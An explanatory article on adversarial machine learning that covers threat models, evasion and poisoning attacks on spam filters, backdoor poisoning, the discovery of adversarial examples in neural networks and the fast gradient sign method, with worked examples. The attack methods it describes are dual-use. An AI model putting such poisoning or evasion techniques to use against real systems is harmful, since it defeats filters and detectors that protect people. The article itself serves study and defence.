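# Adversarial examples and data poisoning: how learned models are attacked through their inputs and their training data

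## Learned models and the two points at which they can be attacked

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on programs that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. A learned model follows rules that a training procedure extracted from examples, rather than rules that a person wrote. This gives an attacker two openings. The attacker can alter an input to the finished model, such as an email or a photograph, until the model gets it wrong. An input deliberately altered in this way, within a stated limit, is called an adversarial example. The attacker can also corrupt the resulting model by adding or altering training examples. This is called data poisoning.

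Both attacks undermine the assumption, made by most learning methods, that the data a model receives in use comes from the same distribution as its training data. Real data drifts from that distribution anyway, but an attacker violates the assumption on purpose. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) treats this deliberate violation as the central problem.

### How a classifier learns

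A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of labels. A spam filter has two labels, spam and legitimate. It works on an email as a list of numbers x, for instance how often each word of some vocabulary occurs. The filter also contains numbers of its own, its parameters, and training consists in setting them. A linear classifier has one parameter, or weight, for each input number. It multiplies every input number by its weight, adds up the products and looks at the sign of the total. With w for the list of weights, the total is written w·x, and here a total above zero means spam. (An extra input that always equals 1, with a weight of its own, moves the threshold away from zero.)

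A spam filter might count only three words, "prize", "meeting" and "click", and give them the weights w = (0.8, −0.5, 0.3). An email that contains each word once is represented by x = (1, 1, 1). Its score is 0.6, so the filter marks it as spam.

A loss function measures how badly the classifier did on one example. If y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y(w·x)). If the email above is spam, the classifier labels it correctly, but the loss is still 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 because the hinge loss doesn't reach zero until the score reaches 1. If the email is legitimate, the loss is 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. A linear classifier trained on the hinge loss, usually with a penalty on large weights, is called a support vector machine.

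Training searches for parameters that make the average loss on the training examples small, usually by gradient descent. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Where the hinge loss is above zero, its gradient with respect to w is −yx. For the spam email above, this is (−1, −1, −1), so a step of size 0.1 raises every weight by 0.1. The new weights are (0.9, −0.4, 0.4), the score rises to 0.9 and the loss falls to 0.1.

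A spammer cannot change the weights but can change the email. With w fixed, the gradient of the same loss with respect to the input x is −yw. For the original weights this is (−0.8, 0.5, −0.3), and its signs show that using "prize" and "click" less often and "meeting" more often raises the loss. Two extra occurrences of "meeting" lower the score to −0.4, and the email goes through. Many attacks on neural networks use the gradient with respect to the input. A neural network stacks many linear steps with a simple non-linear operation between them and may have billions of parameters, but software computes its gradients with respect to the weights and the input just as readily. The usual loss for a neural network is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label.

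A norm measures the size of a change to an input. The max norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, and the L2 norm is the straight-line length of the change. For the change (1, −2, 2), the max norm is 2 and the L2 norm is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. The two can differ greatly when there are many coordinates. For example, a change of 0.01 to each of 10,000 pixel values has a max norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of 1. The perturbation size, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make to an input, so its value is meaningful only when the norm is specified.

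Researchers measure error on a test set that they keep separate from the training set, and they often use the same few public datasets. MNIST has 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as frog and truck. ImageNet has more than 14 million photographs labelled by what they show, and most experiments use a subset with 1,000 classes. The Enron dataset contains emails from the staff of the bankrupt energy company, and researchers mix them with spam to test filters. The IMDB dataset has 50,000 film reviews from the IMDB website, each labelled positive or negative.

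### Four questions about the attacker

A defence may work against one attacker and fail against another, so a claim of security needs a threat model. A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, what they know, and what they can change and by how much.

Spammers mostly want a filter to let their mail through, but other people may want it to block legitimate mail. Barreno and colleagues imagine an unscrupulous merchant who wants a filter to block a competitor's orders. They add that a user who loses enough legitimate mail will probably turn the filter off, which also helps spammers.

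The field describes an attacker's knowledge with terms borrowed from software testing. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines these terms. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's architecture and the settings used in training. A black-box attacker has little or nothing beyond the ability to submit inputs and read the answers. A gray-box attacker is somewhere in between and might, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters.

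The two points of attack differ in what the attacker can change. At test time, a spammer can rewrite an email before sending it to a filter that no longer changes, while at training time the spammer can send emails that the filter will later learn from. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) point out in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that creating a user account can be enough to inject data into a system that trains on what its users supply, whereas modifying data already collected would require compromising the system first. Their attacker can therefore add training points but cannot edit existing ones. A threat model should also specify who assigns the labels. If a person checks every training email by hand, the attacker controls the text of an email but not whether it is labelled as spam.

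How much an attacker can change is measured differently at each point of attack. For an altered image, the measure is ε. For an altered email, the number of added words is more natural. For poisoning, the measure is the poisoned fraction α, the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones, so thirty planted emails added to a thousand genuine ones give α = 0.03.

Poisoning attacks also differ in aim. Indiscriminate poisoning tries to raise the overall error rate, so that the filter blocks legitimate mail of every kind. Targeted poisoning tries to make the filter misclassify chosen inputs, such as one supplier's bid for a contract. Backdoor poisoning teaches the filter to accept any email that contains a trigger, such as an odd string of characters, but leaves it working normally on other mail. The attacker must put the trigger in the training data and later in the email itself.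 According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only poisoning attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

Much of this vocabulary goes back to Barreno and colleagues, who sorted attacks along three axes. The first separates "causative" attacks, which influence training, from "exploratory" attacks, which only exploit the mistakes of a finished model. The second separates integrity attacks, which get harmful inputs accepted, from availability attacks, which get good inputs refused. They describe the third as a spectrum from targeted to indiscriminate. Together the axes give eight classes. Leaving the third axis aside, their spam examples are as follows.

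| | Integrity: spam gets in | Availability: good mail is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Causative (training time) | Send harmless emails built from the words of a coming spam campaign, so that the filter learns to accept them | Send spam stuffed with ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block ordinary mail |
| Exploratory (test time) | Disguise the spam with misspellings or innocent words | Forge the victim's address as the sender of a spam campaign, so that bounces and angry replies bury the inbox |

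To illustrate the top left cell, Barreno and colleagues reorder the words of a sales pitch, "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", to get "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only registers which words occur cannot tell the two apart. The flood of replies in the bottom right cell differs from the other attacks because it does not depend on any weakness in what the filter has learned. Barreno and colleagues found few exploratory availability attacks on learning components, and suspected that an attacker who wants to deny service but cannot influence the training will find easier ways.

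### Attacks on spam filters before neural networks

Spam filters built on word statistics did well at first, until spammers broke up suspicious words with punctuation and padded their messages with innocent ones. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled this contest as a game. The filter was naive Bayes, which weights each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail and adds up the weights, so it is in effect a linear classifier. Each change to a message has a cost for the spammer, because an unrecognizable pitch sells nothing. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that closes the gap between the message's score and the threshold, and sends the altered version only if that cost is below the gain from getting through. In the three-word filter above, the gap is 0.6 and each "meeting" covers 0.5 of it, so two were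 needed. Dalvi and colleagues then derived a filter that anticipates this strategy, and reported that it could greatly outperform a standard one in spam experiments.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek estimated how many added words it takes to get spam past a realistic filter. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters use weights and a threshold, but maximum entropy sets its weights to separate the two classes as well as possible. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers had already tried them. Words that are common in news or Usenet text and rare in spam worked much better. With the right source, 112 of these words would get the median blocked spam past naive Bayes, and 149 would get it past maximum entropy. These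 counts are extrapolated from average word weights. The attack needs no contact with the filter.

A spammer with access to the filter can do better. Lowd and Meek's procedure starts from one legitimate message and one spam message, and changes the first into the second word by word until the filter's label changes. This gives two messages that differ by a single word, one labeled legitimate and the other spam. The attacker then adds dictionary words, one at a time, to the message that is only just spam, and every word that makes the filter label it legitimate is a "good" word. With about 4,300 test messages on average, the attacker got a list from which 20 words were enough to get spam past a maximum entropy filter. A longer search of about 69,000 messages cut the number to 9. The corresponding numbers for naive Bayes were 59 and 29. The maximum entropy filter was more accurate but easier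 to fool, because it put larger weights on individual words.

Frequent retraining was the only effective remedy Lowd and Meek found. Adding good words from the longer search to spam made the naive Bayes filter block 87% less of it and the maximum entropy filter block almost none. After retraining on disguised messages, both filters again blocked about as much as before the attack. The test was easy, however, because it used the same word lists the filters had just been retrained on, and a spammer could begin again with a new list.

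Retraining on incoming mail also lets the sender write part of the training set. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first poisoning attacks targeted software that learns to recognise computer worms, in 2006, and a spam filter, in 2008. Barreno and colleagues describe how one of the worm attacks worked. The attacker adds an irrelevant feature to every malicious sample in the detector's training data. The detector learns to treat that feature as essential to the worm, so it misses the worm when the attacker releases it without the feature.

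Nelson, Barreno and colleagues presented the spam attack in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). They attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter that estimates how strongly each word indicates spam, combines the estimates, and files a message as spam, legitimate or unsure. In their dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails containing a very long list of words. These emails are correctly labelled as spam in the training data, so retraining makes the filter treat every word in the list as slightly stronger evidence of spam. Barreno and colleagues reported the effect on an inbox of about 1,000 training messages when 1% of them, roughly ten emails, were attack mail. Without an attack, the filter delivered 97% of legitimate mail. When the attack emails contained 90,000 common Usenet words, it delivered 47%, sent 24% to the spam folder and marked the rest unsure.

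In a targeted version, the focused attack, the emails contain words the attacker expects to find in one particular future message. At the same 1%, when the attacker guessed half of the words in the target, the filter classed only about 6% of target messages as legitimate.

The difference in aim affected how well the defence they tested worked. The defence trains small filters with and without each candidate message, compares their accuracy on a set of known emails, and discards any message that markedly lowers accuracy. It caught every dictionary email, but only 7% of focused attack emails when the attacker knew a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew all of them. This is probably because a focused attack affects a single email that has not arrived yet, and the known emails may look nothing like it. In the unoptimised form they tested, the defence also made training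 take about a hundred times as long.

All of this predates the discovery, in 2013, that tiny changes to an image can fool a neural network.

### Why defenders assume an attacker who knows the system

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer had complete knowledge of the filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), called that assumption unrealistic, and for most spammers it surely is. But their own work on test queries suggests that a spammer's ignorance of the filter protects it only weakly, since an attacker could learn much of the missing information from a few thousand emails.

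The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even when the enemy has everything except the key. Steinhardt and colleagues cite him to justify assuming that the attacker knows both the learning algorithm and the clean training data. They argue that relying on secrecy is poor practice and that a determined attacker can often work out the details anyway. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) concede that attackers seldom know the exact training set, but argue that an attacker could gather a substitute from the same source and that assuming full knowledge gives a worst-case analysis.

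The analogy with ciphers is imperfect. A cipher's secrecy can rest entirely in a key that is short and easy to replace, but a learned model has no obvious counterpart. Barreno and colleagues recommended keeping training data from attackers where possible, while admitting that it is hard to collect data that represent the world fairly and are entirely secret.

The stronger reason for the assumption is that a defence that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands one who has the same powers but knows less, while the reverse does not follow. An attack that depends on full knowledge, however, may be little evidence of what an outsider could do. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, let their attacker see even the test set in advance. They justify this with the example of someone who wants a "fake news" classifier to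 pass every page from one website, and who knows the relevant test inputs because he chose them. An attacker who wants to raise the error on everybody's mail would have to guess what that mail will look like.

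## The discovery of adversarial examples and what counts as one

By 2013, neural networks had become the best programs for recognising objects in photographs. In December of that year, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that such a network can give different answers to two pictures that look the same, which had seemed unlikely. The researchers took photographs that a network had labelled correctly, changed the pixels by amounts too small to notice, and got the network to label them all as ostriches. They named such images "adversarial examples". The paper also reported that single units inside a network are no easier to interpret than random combinations of units.

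### The search for the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues treated the attack as an optimization problem. Let x be an image with m pixel values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let f(x) be the network's label for it, l a wrong label that the attacker has chosen, and r the change to the image. The task is to

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m.

Here ‖r‖₂ is the L2 norm of the change, so the attacker looks for the closest image that the network labels l. The "box constraint" on the right keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1, so the result is still a valid image.

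For a linear classifier with two labels there is a simple formula. The three-word spam filter, with weights (0.8, −0.5, 0.3), gave its example email a score of 0.6. The shortest route to the threshold runs directly against the weights, and its length is the score divided by the L2 norm of the weights, 0.6/0.99, or about 0.61 (if words could occur a fractional number of times). A neural network has no such formula, so Szegedy and colleagues replaced the requirement f(x + r) = l with a penalty:

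minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m.

The loss is for the wrong label l, so it falls as the network gives l a higher probability. The constant c sets how heavily the method penalizes changes to the image. If c is large, leaving the image almost unchanged minimizes the total, and the label stays correct. If c is small, the label flips, but the change may be larger than necessary. The method therefore searches for the value of c that gives the closest adversarial example, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes it.

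For each c, the L-BFGS algorithm does the minimising. It follows the gradient and uses the gradients from recent steps to estimate how the function curves. If the loss were convex, meaning shaped like a single bowl, this procedure would find the closest adversarial example exactly. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so there may be a closer example than the one it finds, and the distances in the paper are upper limits on the smallest change an attacker needs.

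### How small the changes were

Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as the L2 norm of the change divided by the square root of the number of pixel values, which is roughly the typical change per pixel. On AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, or less than two steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. They also attacked a network with about a billion parameters, trained without labels on about 10 million images from YouTube. They had added a car detector to this network, and it no longer recognised the altered cars. They report finding a close adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network.

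The most detailed results are for MNIST. The first three models below are linear classifiers with increasingly heavy penalties on large weights. The last builds on an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input.

| Model | Test error | Training error | Training error with random noise of 0.1 | Average distortion that raises training error to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, penalty 0.0001 | 7.4% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 0.062 |
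| Linear, penalty 0.01 | 9.4% | 10% | 10.1% | 0.10 |
| Linear, penalty 1 | 20% | 21.2% | 18.3% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0% | 0% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0% | 0% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder with 400 units | 1.9% | 0.57% | 0.8% | 0.086 |

Random noise of size 0.1 is larger than most of the adversarial changes, yet it hardly affected the error. Even noise of size 1, which makes the digits barely readable, left 51% of them correctly classified. So the direction of an adversarial change matters far more than its size. The table also shows that linear classifiers are vulnerable, although the paper's title and most of its discussion concern deep networks. A heavier weight penalty made the linear classifier more resistant to adversarial changes, but at the heaviest setting it misclassified one digit in five even on unaltered digits.

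### Whether one network's adversarial examples fool another

Szegedy and colleagues then tested for transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to cause errors in another. They first used models with different architectures trained on the same images. Changes made for the 200-unit network caused an error rate of 20.3% in the 100-unit network, which made no errors on the unaltered images. In the opposite direction, the error rate was 6.6%. Changes made for the most heavily penalised linear classifier caused errors in both networks nearly half the time, but they were also more than twice as large.

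Some of the apparent transfer is error that the models already made on unaltered images. The most heavily penalised linear classifier misread 21.1% of the digits altered to fool the 100-unit network, but it also misread 21.2% of the unaltered digits.

For a harder test, they split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 images, trained networks of the same architecture on each half, and altered the test images. Changes made for the first network raised the second network's error to only 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they scaled those changes up to a distortion of 0.1, the second network's error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of 0.1. Scaled changes made for the second network raised the first network's error to 27%.

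Transfer was probably weak before scaling because the search stops at the smallest change that works. The altered image therefore lies just across the boundary between two labels, and a slightly different boundary in another network is enough to put it back on the correct side. The scaled result is better evidence that networks trained on separate data share weaknesses. Attackers later used transfer against systems they could not inspect.

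Szegedy and colleagues also mixed adversarial examples into the training data. The test error of a small MNIST network fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with only a weight penalty. The error fell only when they made adversarial changes to the outputs of the hidden layers as well as to the images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the slow search made this kind of training impractical at the time.

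### Two early attempts at an explanation

One possible explanation is that a deep network amplifies small changes, and the paper includes a bound on how much. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and sets negative results to zero. Adding constants leaves the distance between two inputs unchanged, and setting negatives to zero never increases it. The layer therefore cannot stretch a distance by more than the largest singular value of its matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. If L₁, …, L_K are these limits for the K layers and φ(x) is the output of the last one, then

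‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K × ‖r‖.

For AlexNet's eight weight layers, the limits were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4, which multiply to about 790,000.

This number is only an upper bound. A change grows that much only if it lines up with the direction of greatest stretch in every layer, and there may be no such change. Szegedy and colleagues point out that a small enough bound would prove that no nearby adversarial example exists, but a large one does not prove that any exist. The statistician Cosma Shalizi objected to the explanation in slides from 2014, which he later posted as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2019). The bound covers the function as a whole, whereas adversarial examples depend on how the function behaves close to particular images. The bound also does not explain transfer.

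Szegedy and colleagues also guessed at why an accurate network could fail on so many inputs so close to ordinary images. Adversarial inputs might be extremely improbable, so that they almost never appear in a test set, yet dense, so that there is one near virtually every test image. The researchers compared these inputs to the rational numbers. Every interval contains a rational number, but a number drawn at random from the interval is almost certain to be irrational.

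The comparison fails if taken literally, because the outputs of these networks vary continuously with the input. If a network clearly prefers the right label for an image, it also prefers that label throughout some small region around the image, so adversarial inputs can't be everywhere. The experiments are consistent with a looser version, in which rare pockets of adversarial inputs lie near most images but not arbitrarily near. David Choi suggested a reason for this when Shalizi presented the paper to a reading group. In a space with very many dimensions, most of the volume of a solid body lies close to its surface, so most images may lie close to some boundary between labels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy soon proposed a different explanation, based on linearity.

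### The earlier attack by Biggio and colleagues

Szegedy and colleagues were not the first to use gradients to fool a classifier. Earlier in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, had attacked support vector machines and small neural networks. Their attacker begins with a malicious input x⁰ and solves

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

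where g is the classifier's score for "malicious" and d is a measure of distance suited to the application. The attack follows the gradient downhill and moves back inside the limit whenever it steps outside. Szegedy and colleagues fixed the wrong label and looked for the smallest change, whereas Biggio and colleagues fixed the largest permitted change and looked for the most confident error. They gave a practical reason for this choice, which is that the defender can defeat an input that barely crosses the boundary by adjusting the threshold slightly.

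The main test was a detector for malicious PDF files, which counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a file. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing content might break the file. When a linear support vector machine was set to flag 0.5% of harmless files by mistake, adding five to ten keywords almost always got malware past it. In an early case of transfer, the attack worked nearly as well when the attacker trained a substitute model on 100 files labelled by the detector and designed the attack against the substitute.

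Neural networks seemed much more robust at first, but only because their scores were nearly flat around many malicious files, so the attack had no gradient to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that steered the search towards files resembling legitimate ones, the attack succeeded far more often.

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, complain that many papers date the field from Szegedy and colleagues. They trace it to the spam work of Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and argue that research on deep networks independently rediscovered known phenomena. They are largely right about attacks at test time. The spam work established that an attacker can search for an easy change that defeats a classifier, and Biggio and colleagues had a general gradient method that applied to neural networks. But Biggio and colleagues tested only small networks, and their changes to images of digits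 were visible. Szegedy and colleagues showed that large image classifiers with excellent test scores fail on changes people can't see, and that the failures carry over to networks trained on other data.

### Hard cases for the definition

The usual definition now combines features of both papers. If y is the true label of an image x, then x′ is an adversarial example for a model f when f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, for some stated norm. *SDM* (2026), a paper on measuring robustness, still defines the term this way. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, prefer a much broader definition from a 2017 blog post by Goodfellow and others, in which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. The two definitions differ in several cases.

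Random noise that happens to flip a label meets the first definition if it is small enough, although nobody designed it to fool the model. Noise this small seldom works, so researchers use it mainly as a baseline. An attacker who can keep trying is more likely to succeed. Gilmer and colleagues drew lines at random angles across MNIST digits and gave the resulting images to a classifier with the best defence then known for that dataset. The median number of tries before an error was six.

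An unaltered photograph that the model misclassifies also satisfies the formula, with a change of zero, although Szegedy and colleagues considered only images that the network had first classified correctly. Gilmer and colleagues focus on whether an attacker supplied it. They call supplying such a photograph the "test set attack", and give the example of people who fooled a phone app for recognising hot dogs with pictures of a granola bar and a traffic cone. Calling an unaltered photograph an adversarial example is odd, but a defence that raises the error rate on ordinary images makes this attack easier.

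The formula doesn't apply to fooling images, which people cannot recognise as anything, because they have neither a starting image nor a true label. The broader definition includes them if an attacker uses them. In experiments from 2014 that Shalizi summarises, Nguyen and colleagues evolved fooling images that resembled static or abstract patterns, and networks assigned them to familiar categories with at least 99.6% confidence. Gilmer and colleagues cite an audio version, in which noises that people cannot understand act as commands to a voice assistant.

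If a change is large enough to alter what an image shows, the model's new answer may be correct. Biggio and colleagues encountered this problem when they altered a handwritten 3 until their classifier read it as a 7. With the extra term in the search, the result looked like a mixture of the two digits, and its correct label is unclear. Keeping the change imperceptible avoids the problem, and *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) gives this as the reason for the requirement. The formula likewise assumes that every image within ε of x has the same label as x.

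However, a norm measures this badly. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable but usually counts as a large change in any norm. Gilmer and colleagues also reduced the accuracy of the same defended classifier to zero by altering only the background of MNIST digits. The digits remained readable, but a limit loose enough to allow these changes would also have allowed turning one digit into another.

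A sticker on a stop sign is plainly visible, and it is a small change only in the number of pixels it alters. It still counts as an adversarial example if the stated limit is on the area covered rather than on visibility. The limit need not involve human vision. *NetDiffuser* (2026), which describes an attack on network intrusion detectors, replaces imperceptibility with constraints specific to network traffic.

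### What real attackers are limited to

Gilmer and colleagues mainly criticised papers on defences for claiming to improve security without examining what limits an attacker would actually face. They distinguished five kinds of limit and looked for a realistic attack to fit each one.

| What the attacker may submit | Realistic example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change nobody can detect | None found |
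| A given input with any change that preserves its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match, cropped to escape a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine | A disguise that gets a banned person past a face-recognition camera and a guard |
| Any input that carries a required content or function | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Anything at all | An image or mask that unlocks a stolen phone |

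The pirate has no reason to hide the cropping, because people who want to watch the boxing match will put up with it. Papers on small changes often used the stop sign as an example, but an attacker who wants to cause a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Either method works every time and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues found no case where an attacker needs undetectable changes, though they call their survey a first, cursory step, and such cases may exist. The burden of showing one falls on anyone who presents a defence against tiny changes as a security measure.

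Their argument that such defences may do harm is more debatable. Many of the defences they reviewed increased error on ordinary test images, and they concluded that designers should assume this makes a system less secure. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed in a separate passage. He argued that the total number of errors matters less to an attacker than whether the errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. The fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, finds such errors very reliably even though they occupy a tiny part of the input space. He therefore wanted designers to weigh ordinary accuracy against robustness according to how often they expect attacks. In one comparison, a defended model was the better choice only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

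Tests with small changes are still useful under the broader definition, but mostly for detecting failure. An attacker who can make any change that preserves content can also make a tiny one, so a model that fails these tests is insecure against that attacker too. Passing them doesn't show that the model can withstand a crop or a sticker. Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the small-change problem as an easily evaluated toy problem and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018, the best solutions had not carried over.

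## The linear explanation of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy

In December 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks err on these inputs because they are too linear. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) lists this as the first theory to trace the problem to excessive linearity in spaces with many dimensions. The first guesses about adversarial examples had blamed the complexity of deep networks. A network's outputs might change so sharply between training images that a tiny step lands on a wrong label, in which case averaging several networks or penalising complicated ones might help.

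The argument has four premises:

1. If no coordinate of an input changes by more than the precision of the sensor or file format, the classifier's answer should not change.
2. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average absolute size m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight shifts the score by ε·m·n. With enough inputs the shift is large even when ε is tiny.
3. Trained neural networks behave almost linearly, so the same kind of change works on them.
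4. Networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a change that fools one network tends to fool others.

The claim about linear models follows from arithmetic. The claims that networks are almost linear and that different networks learn similar weights could both have turned out false, and most of the paper's experiments bear on them.

### The precision of an input

Digital images usually store each pixel value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels of brightness. The file drops any detail finer than 1/255 of the full range, so a classifier should not react to such detail. Goodfellow and colleagues restrict this premise to problems with well-separated classes. Every classifier has a boundary where its label changes, and two inputs on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close together. If the classes are well separated, the boundary can lie in the space between them, where there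 are no real images.

The premise describes how a classifier should behave, but ordinary training does not enforce it. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) make this point in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes. They find it unsurprising that models trained this way are vulnerable, because training minimises the average loss on typical data and takes no account of an adversary.

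Taken strictly, the premise covers only changes that are too small to store. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, note that some changes this small can fool a model that accepts 32-bit numbers, even though an 8-bit file cannot represent them. An attacker who has to submit an ordinary image file could not use such a change, because rounding would erase it.

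### How small changes add up

If η is the change to the input, a linear model's score becomes

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

The attacker may change each coordinate by at most ε, so the weighted sum increases most when the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative, which gives η = ε sign(w). Each coordinate then contributes ε times the absolute value of its weight. The total increase is ε‖w‖₁, where the L1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. This equals ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of weights.

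An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Suppose that every weight has size 0.05 and that ε is 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Each pixel then shifts the score by 0.0125, and together they shift it by 784 × 0.0125 = 9.8. Logistic regression is a linear classifier that turns a score s into the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If it gives the correct label a probability of 99.9%, the score is about 6.9. The attack lowers the score to about −2.9 and the probability to about 5%.

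Random noise of the same size has far less effect. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.25 at random, each contribution is still 0.0125 in size, but the signs vary and most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so it is 0.0125 × 28 = 0.35, or 1/28 of the attack's shift. This fits the finding of Szegedy and colleagues that noise larger than most of their adversarial changes barely affected the error.

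Goodfellow and colleagues compare the effect to steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside other content. A linear model responds only to the part of the input that lines up with its weights, even if that part is faint and the rest of the picture is strong. Few people expect this, because in three dimensions there are too few small effects to add up to a large one.

The shift grows with the number of inputs. With the same weights and an ε of only 1/255, it is 0.15 for an MNIST digit, which would rarely change a label. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, which has about 150,000 input values, it is 29.5. This comparison assumes that weights stay the same size as inputs are added, which is not necessarily true. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found in experiments that adversarial examples were easier to construct in higher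 dimensions, but left open whether the cause is geometry and data or the architecture of the networks.

### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network has no single list of weights to push against. It does have a gradient, and if it behaves almost linearly, the gradient at one input predicts what happens at nearby inputs. Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss of a network with parameters θ on an input x with label y, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to x. For a small change η,

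J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η·g.

Treating this approximation as exact is called linearizing the loss. The attacker can then ignore the first term, which η does not affect, and make η·g as large as possible. That is the problem just solved for the linear model, with g in place of w. Coordinate i contributes ηᵢgᵢ, which is at most ε|gᵢ|, and it reaches that value when ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. The adversarial example is therefore

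x′ = x + ε sign(g),

and the approximation predicts that the loss rises by ε‖g‖₁. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method.

Applied to the three-word spam filter, the method lowers the counts of "prize" and "click" by ε and raises the count of "meeting" by ε. The weights were (0.8, −0.5, 0.3), so the score falls by 1.6ε. The email started with a score of 0.6, so it gets through once ε exceeds 0.375 (again allowing fractional word counts).

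The method uses only the sign of each gradient component, so a pixel with almost no influence on the loss moves as far as the most influential one. This is the best choice under a max-norm limit, because moving one pixel doesn't reduce how far another can move. Under an L2 limit, the change that most increases the linearized loss is proportional to the gradient itself and concentrates on the influential pixels. The formula that Papernot and colleagues print for the method omits the sign function, so ε no longer limits the change to each pixel.

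The method needs only one gradient per image, which made it practical for Goodfellow and colleagues to train networks on adversarial examples. It works less well when the network is nonlinear between x and x′, because it chooses a direction using only the gradient at x. For this reason, Mądry and colleagues strongly discouraged using it to build or test defences, and recommended taking several smaller steps.

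### Telling 3s from 7s

For a linear model the method involves no approximation and finds the most damaging change that the max norm allows. Goodfellow and colleagues used logistic regression on MNIST 3s and 7s to study this case. With labels y of +1 and −1, and a constant b added to the score, the loss on one image is

softplus(−y(w·x + b)), where softplus(z) = log(1 + eᶻ).

The softplus function is close to zero when z is very negative and close to z when z is large. The loss is therefore almost zero for a confident correct answer and grows with the model's confidence in a wrong one.

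The gradient with respect to x points in the direction −yw, so the worst permitted change is −εy sign(w). Substituting x − εy sign(w) for x lowers y(w·x + b) by exactly ε‖w‖₁, because y² = 1. The loss on the attacked image is

softplus(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)).

The formula printed in the paper, softplus(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)), is correct only for y = 1. When y = −1, it subtracts ε‖w‖₁ instead of adding it, as if the attack lowered the loss. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, traced the error to a label missing from the gradient. The error does not affect the attack itself, because the attack's general formula uses the gradient of the loss with the label included.

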